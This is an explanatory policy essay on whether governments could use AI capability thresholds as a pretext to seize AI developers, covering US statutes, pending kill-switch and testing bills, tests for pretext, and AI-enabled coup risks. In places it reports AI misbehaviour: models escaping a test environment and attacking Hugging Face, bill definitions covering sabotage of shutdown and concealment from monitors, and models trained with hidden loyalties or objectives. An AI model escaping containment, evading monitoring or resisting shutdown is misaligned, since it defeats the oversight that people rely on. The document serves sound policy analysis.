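# Could governments use AI capability thresholds as a pretext to seize AI developers, and what would stop them?

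## What is a capability trigger, and what could it let a government do?

A capability threshold is a stated level of what an AI system can do, above which different rules apply to the system or its developer. Lawmakers can describe the level directly, for example as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon. They can also use a proxy that is easier to measure, usually the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses such a proxy and includes a procedure for developers to object.

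A capability trigger is a legal rule that gives a government new powers over an AI developer once an official finds that a model has crossed such a threshold, or that a listed kind of incident has happened. If a model could run a large cyberattack on its own, few people would want the state to wait for a new statute. The worry is that people in power could use the same finding as a pretext for taking over a company whose technology they want for other purposes. How serious that worry is depends on which powers the finding gives the government.

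A government's options also depend on what there is to take. A trained AI model consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, even without the developer's permission. A government could therefore take an AI company's most valuable asset while leaving its offices, shareholders and chief executive in place. But the copy would become outdated, and a government that also wanted the next model would need the engineers and data centers. "Seizure" here therefore means a government taking control of a developer's models, computers, staff or corporate decisions without the developer's free consent, whether or not it takes ownership.

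State interventions fall into a rough order from mild to drastic. The mildest is a demand for information, such as test results or incident reports. Next is a containment order, which stops, restricts or secures a model but gives the government no right to use it. Compelled service benefits the government directly, because the company must supply it ahead of other customers or against the company's will. The remaining steps are an equity stake, control of the board (through seats, vetoes or an appointed administrator) and finally full ownership, usually called nationalization.

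The ladder is only rough. A government that demands "information" that includes the model weights can get more than it would from a minority shareholding, and buying a stake from a willing company is not a seizure.

The US government has already taken equity in companies in other industries. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, and the next month the government took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. At US Steel, in June 2025, it instead got a "golden share" that has almost no economic value but lets the president veto listed decisions, such as moving production abroad. A government can therefore own part of a company without controlling it, or control some of its decisions with almost no financial stake, and one that wants to direct a company may find the veto more useful than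 the shares. None of these deals was based on a capability finding. The companies negotiated them, but with a government that could withhold grants or block a merger, so it is debatable how freely they consented.

### What current law offers

The most readily available American statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the administration threatened to use against the AI developer Anthropic in 2026. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces it to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Congress passed it in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, with seven titles that covered wages, prices, labor disputes and consumer credit as well as arms production. Title II let the president requisition materials and property, but Congress let that title lapse on June 30, 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. A president could not use the Act today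 to take a developer's weights or data centers outright.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president seize a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses to fill certain mandatory military orders. Congress wrote this provision with factories in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a company that sells access to software.

The remaining parts of the DPA mostly concern contracts and money. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other work (a priority order), and to steer materials, services and facilities toward defense needs (allocation). For an AI developer, a priority order could mean serving the Pentagon before commercial customers, or setting aside a block of computing time. Allocation could mean directing scarce chips to one data center over another. This is compelled service. Calling it seizure would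 be a stretch if an order only moved the government ahead of other customers, but an order that tied up most of a developer's computers for military work would be hard to describe as anything else. Whether a priority order could make a company produce something it does not sell, such as a version of its model without the usual restrictions on use, is a harder question. Title I covers contracts for "materials and services", and both sides could find support in that wording.

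None of this requires a capability trigger. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can use Title I when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. It says he must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significantly dislocating the civilian market. In the statute, those two findings apply to controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so a single priority order to a single developer may not need them. A finding that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would therefore give a president supporting evidence, but the law does not require one.

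The Act can also support the mildest form of intervention. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report training runs above 10^26 computing operations. This was a true capability trigger, though a mild one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Title III of the Act relies on inducements: loans, loan guarantees, purchases, subsidies and the installation of equipment in private plants.

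The DPA is in force, but most of it is under a sunset clause, meaning it expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 reauthorizations by 2023, many of them stopgaps. It lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991, after which Congress backdated the renewal. It lapsed again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records, and later to September 30. The draft stopgap in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry to December 11, 2026. The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR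 signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extended. When Congress returns from the midterm elections, it will face many programs that expire on December 11, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A few DPA provisions, including the review of foreign takeovers, are permanent.

A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, is pending after the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. It would extend the Act to September 2031, limit its use for equity investments, and confine Title I to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The restriction on Title I may be weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies.

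The government can already stop a model without an AI statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that officials had learned of a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit security flaws. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. They were in effect a containment order, based on a claim about what a model could do once someone defeated its safeguards.

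### The AI Kill Switch Act as a worked example

Members of Congress have introduced or plan to introduce several trigger bills, none of which has become law. As written or described by their sponsors, none would let the government take over a developer. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar proposal focus on stopping AI activity. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to hand over their model weights for testing, which is closer to seizure than anything in the other three.

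The *AI Kill Switch Act* is the clearest example of the type. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The week before, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had disclosed a break-in by an autonomous agent, which turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Anadolu Agency calls OpenAI's disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst. But the sponsor's copy is stamped July 13, days before anyone outside knew of the attack. The sponsors already had a text ready when the incident gave them an occasion to introduce it. There is nothing sinister in that, but emergency powers are often drafted before the emergency.

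The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Within 90 days, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions by rule, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would weigh cost, national security, model capabilities and any "other factors" they find relevant.

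Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
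- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item about deaths and damage includes a number. The loss-of-control definition gives grave examples, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but they follow the word "including", so they do not limit the definition. Read literally, it would cover a coding agent that ignored its instructions and reorganized the wrong folder. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. Anadolu Agency doubts it, since the attack began inside an evaluation. An official who wanted it to count could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they did the damage.

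The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The president can dismiss all three at will. The bill sets no standard of proof for the decision and gives outside technical bodies no role in it.

Having made the determination, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Proportionality is the only limit on an actual emergency order. The bill lists a range of steps, but only as things the Secretary must consider when writing the general rules: slowing the system, disabling a capability, suspending the system, moving users to an earlier version, and shutting the system down. The bill's sponsors and much of the coverage nonetheless describe a graduated response, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents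 as a framework running from an initial slowdown to full shutdown.

The company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no switch and no direct access to the servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practical and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance through audits, data feeds or on-site inspections, and Congress would get a report. Orders would not expire automatically after a set period.

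A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to petition the same Secretary who issued it for reconsideration. The order stays in effect while the petition is pending, and the petition fails if the Secretary has not ruled within five days. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of its issue. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company just over the revenue threshold would lose a year's covered revenue in 25 days, so in practice it would comply first and litigate afterwards.

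The bill therefore gives the government a power to stop models. But its list of possible orders begins with "may include", so a government lawyer could argue that a proportionate action might be to deposit a copy of the weights with a federal laboratory for safekeeping. The company's lawyer would answer that every action on the list limits a model rather than transferring it. The company's argument is stronger, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that bars any order giving the government possession or use of a model. The bill, now H.R. 9917, was in committee at the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page.

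### The other three bills

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which has drawn attention for mentioning nationalization. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and direct it to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The program would only draft these proposals, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could nationalize a company.

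The clause that would take effect immediately requires any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to provide, on request, whatever the program needs, which may include source code, training data and model weights. The developer may not deploy the system until it complies, and violations cost at least $1 million a day. The amount of computing is enough to trigger the requirement, without any incident or finding of danger. The stated purpose is testing, and the bill gives the department no right to use the weights for anything else. But the government would end up with a working copy of each leading model, and whether it used the copy for other purposes would depend on rules and loyalties inside the government. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* page, in a copy from June 2026, shows no action since the bill went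 to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, came out on the same July day as the Kill Switch Act. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four colleagues. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents it mainly as a system of audits and reports that grows stricter with a developer's size. The trigger, in section 8, is a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. Like the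 Kill Switch Act, the bill would let the government stop a developer's work. It goes further than the Kill Switch Act does explicitly, because it expressly covers training and the company's own use of its model, but its orders are time-limited. The bill was at an early stage, with the name of the House committee still blank in the sponsors' copy.

This bill defines "imminent" more broadly than a reader would expect. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A foreseeable risk that exists at all is arguably present, even though the harm could be years away. The definition also excludes any risk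 from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a dangerous model in federal hands would not count as a catastrophic risk as long as the use was lawful.

The bills also differ in who can change the threshold, which may matter as much to the risk of abuse as where the threshold starts. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can broaden or narrow the definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce officials raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Under S. 2938, a new definition has no force until Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. An administration that wanted to bring a particular company within reach could do so far more easily under the Kill Switch Act than under the other two bills.

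A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go furthest in stopping AI development. It would ban artificial superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI work until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what it can do and sets no computing threshold. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This definition leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it than any other threshold here, and governments have interpreted "undermining" too broadly before.

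Common Dreams reports that the bill's penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which would lose the right to do business. This is still a ban and not a takeover, but someone has to take charge of the weights and data centers of a company that can no longer operate. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote that Sanders introduced the bill on September 3, 2026. His own office called it "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

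## What makes a seizure pretextual, and how could an outsider tell?

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real or decisive reason for an official act. Murray (2020), in *Pretext in Administrative Law*, imagines a US broadcasting regulator that changes its policy on nudity. The regulator has the power to police indecency, but its real, unstated reason is to please the president by appealing to Evangelical voters. A seizure could work the same way. The law might allow it, and the model might even be dangerous, but the government could still be acting for another reason. An outsider therefore couldn't identify a pretext just by checking whether the danger was real. Even if it wasn't, officials might have made an honest mistake.

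### Five cases

Suppose a law lets a minister take control of a developer's model once government testers find that it can break into a well-defended electricity network in at least 10 of 20 attempts. The companies and scores below are also hypothetical.

The crudest pretext is fabricated evidence, such as an official changing the model's test score from 3 successes to 13. Several people would know the true score, and anyone able to rerun the test could expose the lie.

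Exaggerating what a real test result shows is harder to detect than lying about the score. Suppose the model succeeds 11 times on a practice network whose alarms the testers had switched off, and the minister announces that it can take down the national grid. Repeating the test would give much the same score, so an outsider would have to know how the testers set it up to detect the exaggeration.

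A government can enforce a threshold selectively even when all its findings are correct. For example, three developers' models might each succeed 12 times on the same capability test, but the minister takes over only the company whose chief executive funded the opposition's campaign. An outsider who saw only that company's results couldn't tell that enforcement was selective.

A government can also use a real danger as an excuse to pursue an unrelated aim. Suppose the model succeeds 18 times against a properly defended network, and even the developer accepts the result. A year earlier, the developer had refused to let the interior ministry use the model to track protesters. The minister takes control, citing the risk to the grid, and hands the model to the interior ministry. Better testing would not prevent this, because the test result was accurate.

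A government could also seize a company because of an honest mistake. Suppose the testers accidentally leave the network's password in a file that the model can read, the model succeeds 17 times, and a minister who sincerely fears a blackout takes over the company. This seizure is not pretextual, though the company loses just as much. Once the company points out the password, a minister acting in good faith should want a new test. If the minister instead promptly finds a different reason to keep control, that may have been the reason all along.

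### When the fear and the ambition are both real

Pretext is hardest to identify when a government has mixed motives, as it probably usually would with AI. The ability to break into a foreign power grid makes a model both frightening and useful to an army. As models become more capable, a government will have more reason both to fear them and to want them.

There are two obvious tests for pretext. Under the but-for test, a seizure is pretextual if the government would not have acted without the improper aim. Under the dominant-motive test, it is pretextual if the improper aim was stronger than the proper one. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, finds that both are widely used in American law and offers a simple way to see how they can give different answers. Each motive gets a strength, and anything above 1 is enough to make the government act. He does not mean the numbers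 as literal psychology. The values in this table are invented to fit a seizure.

| Fear of the model | Improper aim | Would the fear alone have been enough? | Stronger motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | Yes | Fear |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | No | Improper aim |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | No | Fear |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | Yes | Improper aim |

Under both tests, the seizure in the first row is genuine and the one in the second is a pretext. In the third row, the government acted mainly out of fear but would not have acted if it hadn't also wanted the technology. That is a pretext under the but-for test but not under the dominant-motive test. In the fourth row, the results are reversed because the government mostly wanted the technology but would have acted on the danger alone. The dominant-motive test can also fail to give an answer. Verstein points out that when there are three equal motives, each may be necessary while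 none dominates.

The but-for test is the more practical of the two for an outsider, who can look at what the government did about other models with the same score, or what it did last year. There is no similar evidence of how badly a minister wanted something. The test requires that the state *would* have acted on the danger alone. It is not enough that the state *could* have, which a government lawyer can nearly always argue. US courts insist on that difference when a company claims that the government punished it for its speech.

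A grave danger creates another problem, because any government would have responded to it. The solution is to apply the test to each measure separately. In the protester example, stopping the model passes because the minister would have done so in any case, but transferring it to the interior ministry fails.

It is also unclear whose motive counts. A seizure would pass through testers, lawyers, ministers and perhaps a president, and Verstein notes that motives are much harder to establish for a group than for one person. It makes sense to start with whoever could have blocked the seizure. If the president wanted revenge, the seizure could still be pretextual even though the testers were sincere.

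### Signs to look for

Outsiders cannot observe a motive, so they have to infer it. In a 1977 case about zoning and race, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to evidence such as the events leading up to a decision, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. For the seizure of an AI developer, five signs seem most useful, though each can have an innocent explanation:

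- The government decided before it had the test results. It may have had intelligence from another source.
- It left alone rivals whose models had equal scores. The rivals may have agreed to fix the problem, or may have had better security.
- The remedy exceeds the risk, as when officials worried about public access take the weights instead of closing the access. They may have had grounds to doubt that the developer would comply.
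- Officials gave other reasons in public, such as the company's politics. Politicians also insult companies that they have good reason to regulate.
- The government withheld the test data. Publishing a test of biological weapons knowledge could be dangerous, though that hardly justifies hiding the results from the developer itself.

All five signs appeared in some form in the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. The government was shutting the company out of federal work, not seizing it, but an outsider would look for the same signs in a seizure. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress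 created to address sabotage by adversaries.

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government's actions against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the announcements. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law allowed Hegseth to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but he told every military contractor to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He also publicly accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Anthropic saw the documents behind the formal designation only after it sued. The government then filed the entire record on the public docket, so secrecy can hardly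 explain the delay.

Lin also relied on a sixth sign, that the government did not act as if it believed its own warning. Days before the announcements, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services under the Defense Production Act, which implied that the military could not do without them. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive that a deal was "very close". This sign may be the most telling, because an official can word a memo with a court in mind, but it is harder to fake a fear of sabotage while negotiating to buy more from the company accused of it.

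The same record contains what looks like a real mistake. The memo's author assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a "core misunderstanding", because the company has no access to a model once the military has deployed it. The government dropped that claim in court but kept the designation, citing instead possible flaws in future versions and a lack of trust. The same record can evidently show both a mistaken belief and an improper motive, so an outsider who finds a mistake should still look for an improper motive.

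### How far should one sign move an observer?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of seizures would be pretextual, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of pretextual seizures and 20% of genuine ones. Out of 100 seizures, the sign would appear in 16 of the 20 pretextual ones and 16 of the 80 genuine ones. Half of the seizures with the sign would be pretextual, so seeing it raises the probability of a pretext from 20% to 50%.

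The result depends heavily on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who put the chance that a seizure was pretextual at 5% should raise it to about 17% on seeing the same sign, and someone who began at 50% should raise it to 80%. People who trust the government and people who do not can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree.

A second sign of equal strength would raise the original observer's estimate from 50% to 80%, and a third would raise it to 94%. These figures come from starting with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplying by four for each sign. This method works only if the signs are independent, meaning that among pretextual seizures, and separately among genuine ones, seeing one sign does not make the others more likely.

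The signs would often not be independent. Suppose the government acts in great haste in 16 of the 20 pretextual seizures, to get ahead of the courts, and in 16 of the 80 genuine ones, because the emergency is real. Haste produces three signs: ministers announce the decision before the test report is ready, nobody has had time to test the rivals, and the order is broader than it needs to be. If these signs always appear together when there is haste, and never otherwise, an observer who sees all three is looking at one of 32 cases, of which 16, or 50%, are pretexts. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent would give 94%. Each further sign should be weighed by how much likelier it is under pretext *given the signs already seen*, so in this example the second and third add nothing.

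By the same invented figures, an observer who looks for the sign and does not find it should reduce their estimate of the probability of pretext from 20% to about 6%. In practice the reduction should be smaller, because officials who know what outsiders look for can order the test first and keep their opinions of the company to themselves.

### When the developer cries pretext

A developer facing a justified intervention has a strong incentive to call it a pretext. The accusation is easy to make, and delaying the intervention by a few weeks could be worth a great deal of money. Because developers would make the accusation whether or not the intervention was justified, it is very weak evidence of pretext by itself. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* recounts a similar point from a 2019 dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, that the executive branch's political opponents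 can always accuse it of bad faith.

A developer can help create the signs of a pretext. If it learns that a bad test result is coming, it can publicly criticize the government, and whatever the government does next will look like revenge. An outsider can check whether the criticism began before the company knew it was in trouble. Anthropic passes this check fairly easily because its chief executive had been writing about AI safety long before the dispute.

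Even so, its accusation has failed in one court. On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate order, under another statute, that excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the case rested on the same facts and record as the one in California. The majority nonetheless concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, and found no connection between the order and the company's advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges considered the Pentagon's concern reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)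 reports that Anthropic has challenged the two-to-one ruling.

The two courts were judging somewhat different acts. The California case also covered the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, and a government might drop a supplier over a contract term and then add a boycott out of anger. But this only partly explains the disagreement, because Lin also found retaliation in the Pentagon's own designation. Judges with the same documents disagreed about why the government had acted, and an outsider with a press release and a few leaked scores would find its motive much harder to judge.

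When a developer accuses a government of using a pretext, the developer's conduct is better evidence than the accusation. The accusation is more credible if the developer opens its logs to independent testers and agrees to suspend the disputed model, contesting only the transfer of its weights, because it is giving up revenue to make its case. Outsiders have little reason to side with a developer that calls the finding a pretext but refuses a new test and keeps selling the model.

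## Why would control of an AI developer help those in power stay there?

A leader who wants to stay in office illegally needs the help of many people, and those people can refuse. In March 1920, plotters seized Berlin with armed troops. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored orders, the central bank refused to pay out money, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners abandoned their coup after three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building.

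Elections depend on the same kind of refusal. If a president loses and will not leave, a court can rule against him, but the ruling matters only if police, soldiers and officials stop taking his orders. The fear is that a leader who controlled an AI developer could get by with far fewer of these people. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate.
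2. Capable AI systems could do much of these people's work.
3. Whoever controls the leading developer decides whom its systems obey.
4. A ruler who seizes that developer can therefore do without some of the people whose refusal would have stopped him.

History supports the claim that rulers depend on cooperation, though refusal is an unreliable check. Many armies have fired on crowds when told to.

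AI could help those in power stay there without replacing every official they rely on. Suppose arresting the opposition's organizers before an election would take 1,000 officials, but only 50 would knowingly take part. Without AI, the plan would fail. If AI systems did 95% of the work, such as tracing the organizers and drafting the warrants, those 50 would be enough.

Desk work like this is the easiest part to automate. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out an attack that would once have taken skilled people, any of whom could have refused. But the models had escaped a test, so the incident also suggests that a government could take over a developer and still not control its models. Making arrests and guarding buildings are harder to automate, so a leader would still need some willing police.

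The claim about obedience is mostly right. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and to give some people's instructions priority over others'. They can also refuse by contract, as Anthropic did when it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A government that took over a company could withdraw the company's refusal, which it could not do with a soldier's. But some developers publish their model weights, and any ministry with enough computers can retrain those models without seizing a developer. A seizure adds whatever the best private models can do that the published ones cannot.

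### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI. AXRP's podcast interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI. An ordinary plotter needs followers, secrecy and some advantage over the other side, and the paper describes how AI could supply each of them. The paper is about future systems that are more broadly capable than people, and much of it does not apply to current systems.

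A head of government or a military commander could use AI to replace staff with systems that obey them personally. An army officer usually swears loyalty to a constitution or a country, and may hesitate when an order conflicts with that oath. Engineers could train an AI system to hesitate too, or to do whatever the leader wants. A leader who had seized a developer would have the weights, the computers and at least some of the engineers needed to train it for personal obedience. If engineers resigned in protest, the leader would have to manage with the existing model and whoever stayed.

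A hidden loyalty is harder for others to resist because they don't know about it. For example, a model could pass every security test and then, once it runs the army's logistics, quietly send fuel to the units that back a particular general. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that models that help build their successors could pass such loyalties on, so a loyalty planted before any army used the technology might end up in military systems.

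One experiment suggests that auditors can find a secret loyalty in a model if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data. After a seizure, the people with full access would work for the person the model might secretly serve. But a public takeover would also draw attention from journalists, lawyers and unhappy employees, so an executive or a small group of engineers inside a private company could probably plant a secret loyalty more quietly.

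The paper's remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, including planning, weapons development and breaking into computers. A group with sole access could attack its opponents' systems while they defended themselves with weaker tools. Developers already hold some models back. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links Anthropic's warning to renewed calls for nationalization. A government might not need to own a developer to get exclusive access, because a contract forcing the developer to serve only that government would be enough.

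### Watching, persuading and shutting out opponents

A leader could also use a seized developer for purposes well short of a coup, most obviously surveillance. Governments can already collect more calls and messages than their staff can review. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents, and also relied on a larger network of informants. Language models can transcribe, translate and summarize conversations, which was a large part of what those employees did. The models make mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten its critics may not mind accusing some of the wrong people.

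The evidence on persuasion is better than the evidence on surveillance, but it gives a leader less reason to seize a company. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the models' effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the same methods worked on small models that anyone can download, so a leader could have a persuasive model made cheaply without seizing a developer. He could not easily get the developer's audience that way, the people who already ask its chatbot about the news and would not notice a small change in its answers.

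Controlling a developer would also let a leader deny its models to others. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed how an order about foreign nationals can take a model away from everybody, including newspapers, campaign staff and lawyers who are suing the government, although the controls had nothing to do with silencing the opposition. A military that had already deployed its own copy could keep using it. The leader's opponents would probably switch to a rival developer's model, so cutting them off would work only if the government restricted the rivals too or the seized model was far ahead of them.

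### What oil nationalization suggests

Nobody has yet seized a leading AI developer, so there is no direct test of whether a seizure helps keep a leader in power. The closest systematic evidence comes from oil nationalizations. In *Power Grab* (2020), the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi studied why leaders nationalize oil and whether it helps them stay in power. His data cover 187 countries and 116 years. *Nationalizing Natural Resources* (Bauerle Danzman, Weinthal and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, reports about 60 oil nationalizations between 1900 and 2020.

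Mahdavi distinguishes between owning an oil industry and running it. In a blog post for the Institute for Sustainable Energy Policy at Johns Hopkins University, he notes that the Democratic Republic of Congo nationalized oil in 1999, but its state company only collects taxes and royalties from private producers. Saudi Arabia's state company fully controls operations. His theory is about cases like Saudi Arabia's, which he calls operational nationalization.

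He expects leaders to take over production when they feel insecure in office and also learn that other countries have better deals with the oil companies. In 1971 the shah of Iran accepted a higher tax rate from Western companies as fair, but Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the Emirates got better terms almost at once. The shah took over operations in 1973.

Taking over a company appeals to an insecure leader because it brings in money quickly. A government can tax its own company more heavily than a private one, because a private one might leave. It can also see its own company's real costs. But state companies tend to become less efficient and extract less over time. In UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States*, Mahdavi calls the decision a gamble that brings in more money now at the expense of later investment. A leader who may not last the year has little reason to care about output in ten years. Earlier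 scholars had instead expected that only strong leaders could take the risk.

In the chapter *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, Mahdavi (2020) finds that oil nationalization increases the state's share of oil revenue and makes both leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. He compared countries statistically and drew on interviews with oil experts. He also used revenue forecasts from British Petroleum's archives to estimate what Iran would have earned if the shah had left the oil companies in charge.

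The reviewers raise some cases that fit the argument poorly. The shah took over production, but the companies stopped him from selling freely on the world market, and the monarchy fell in 1979. Iraq had a string of short-lived governments before 1968, but the fairly stable Baathist regime was the one that nationalized. John Duffield, one of the reviewers, suggests that the weakest regimes may be less likely to take control, and thinks a secure leader might nationalize to avoid looking subservient to foreigners.

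Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who introduced the reviews, offers a different explanation for why weak leaders nationalize. A company that expects a leader to fall soon has little reason to renegotiate with him, so he may take over the industry because he cannot get a deal. This could easily happen with AI. A developer might stall if it expected the administration to lose the next election, and the administration might then seize it out of frustration, not as a way to stay in power.

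Timing also makes it hard to isolate how much a takeover helps a leader. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, found that states are most likely to set up national oil companies when prices are high, but high prices help any leader of an oil-exporting country. The wider research on resource wealth is not settled either. Lee points out that it links such wealth both to stable regimes and to frequent civil wars, and that very few studies look at whether individual leaders stay in power.

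Mahdavi's study is therefore decent evidence that taking control of a valuable industry can help a leader stay in office. It is less clear how far this applies to AI, which differs from the industry Mahdavi studied in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker.

The main reason to expect AI to have a larger effect than oil is that oil only produces money. *Authoritarianism and Nationalizing Natural Resources* (Slaski, 2021) describes how authoritarian rulers use that money to pay off potential challengers and fund the repression of opponents. But soldiers still have to accept the pay and follow orders. If AI did some of the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler would have fewer people to pay and fewer who could stop obeying.

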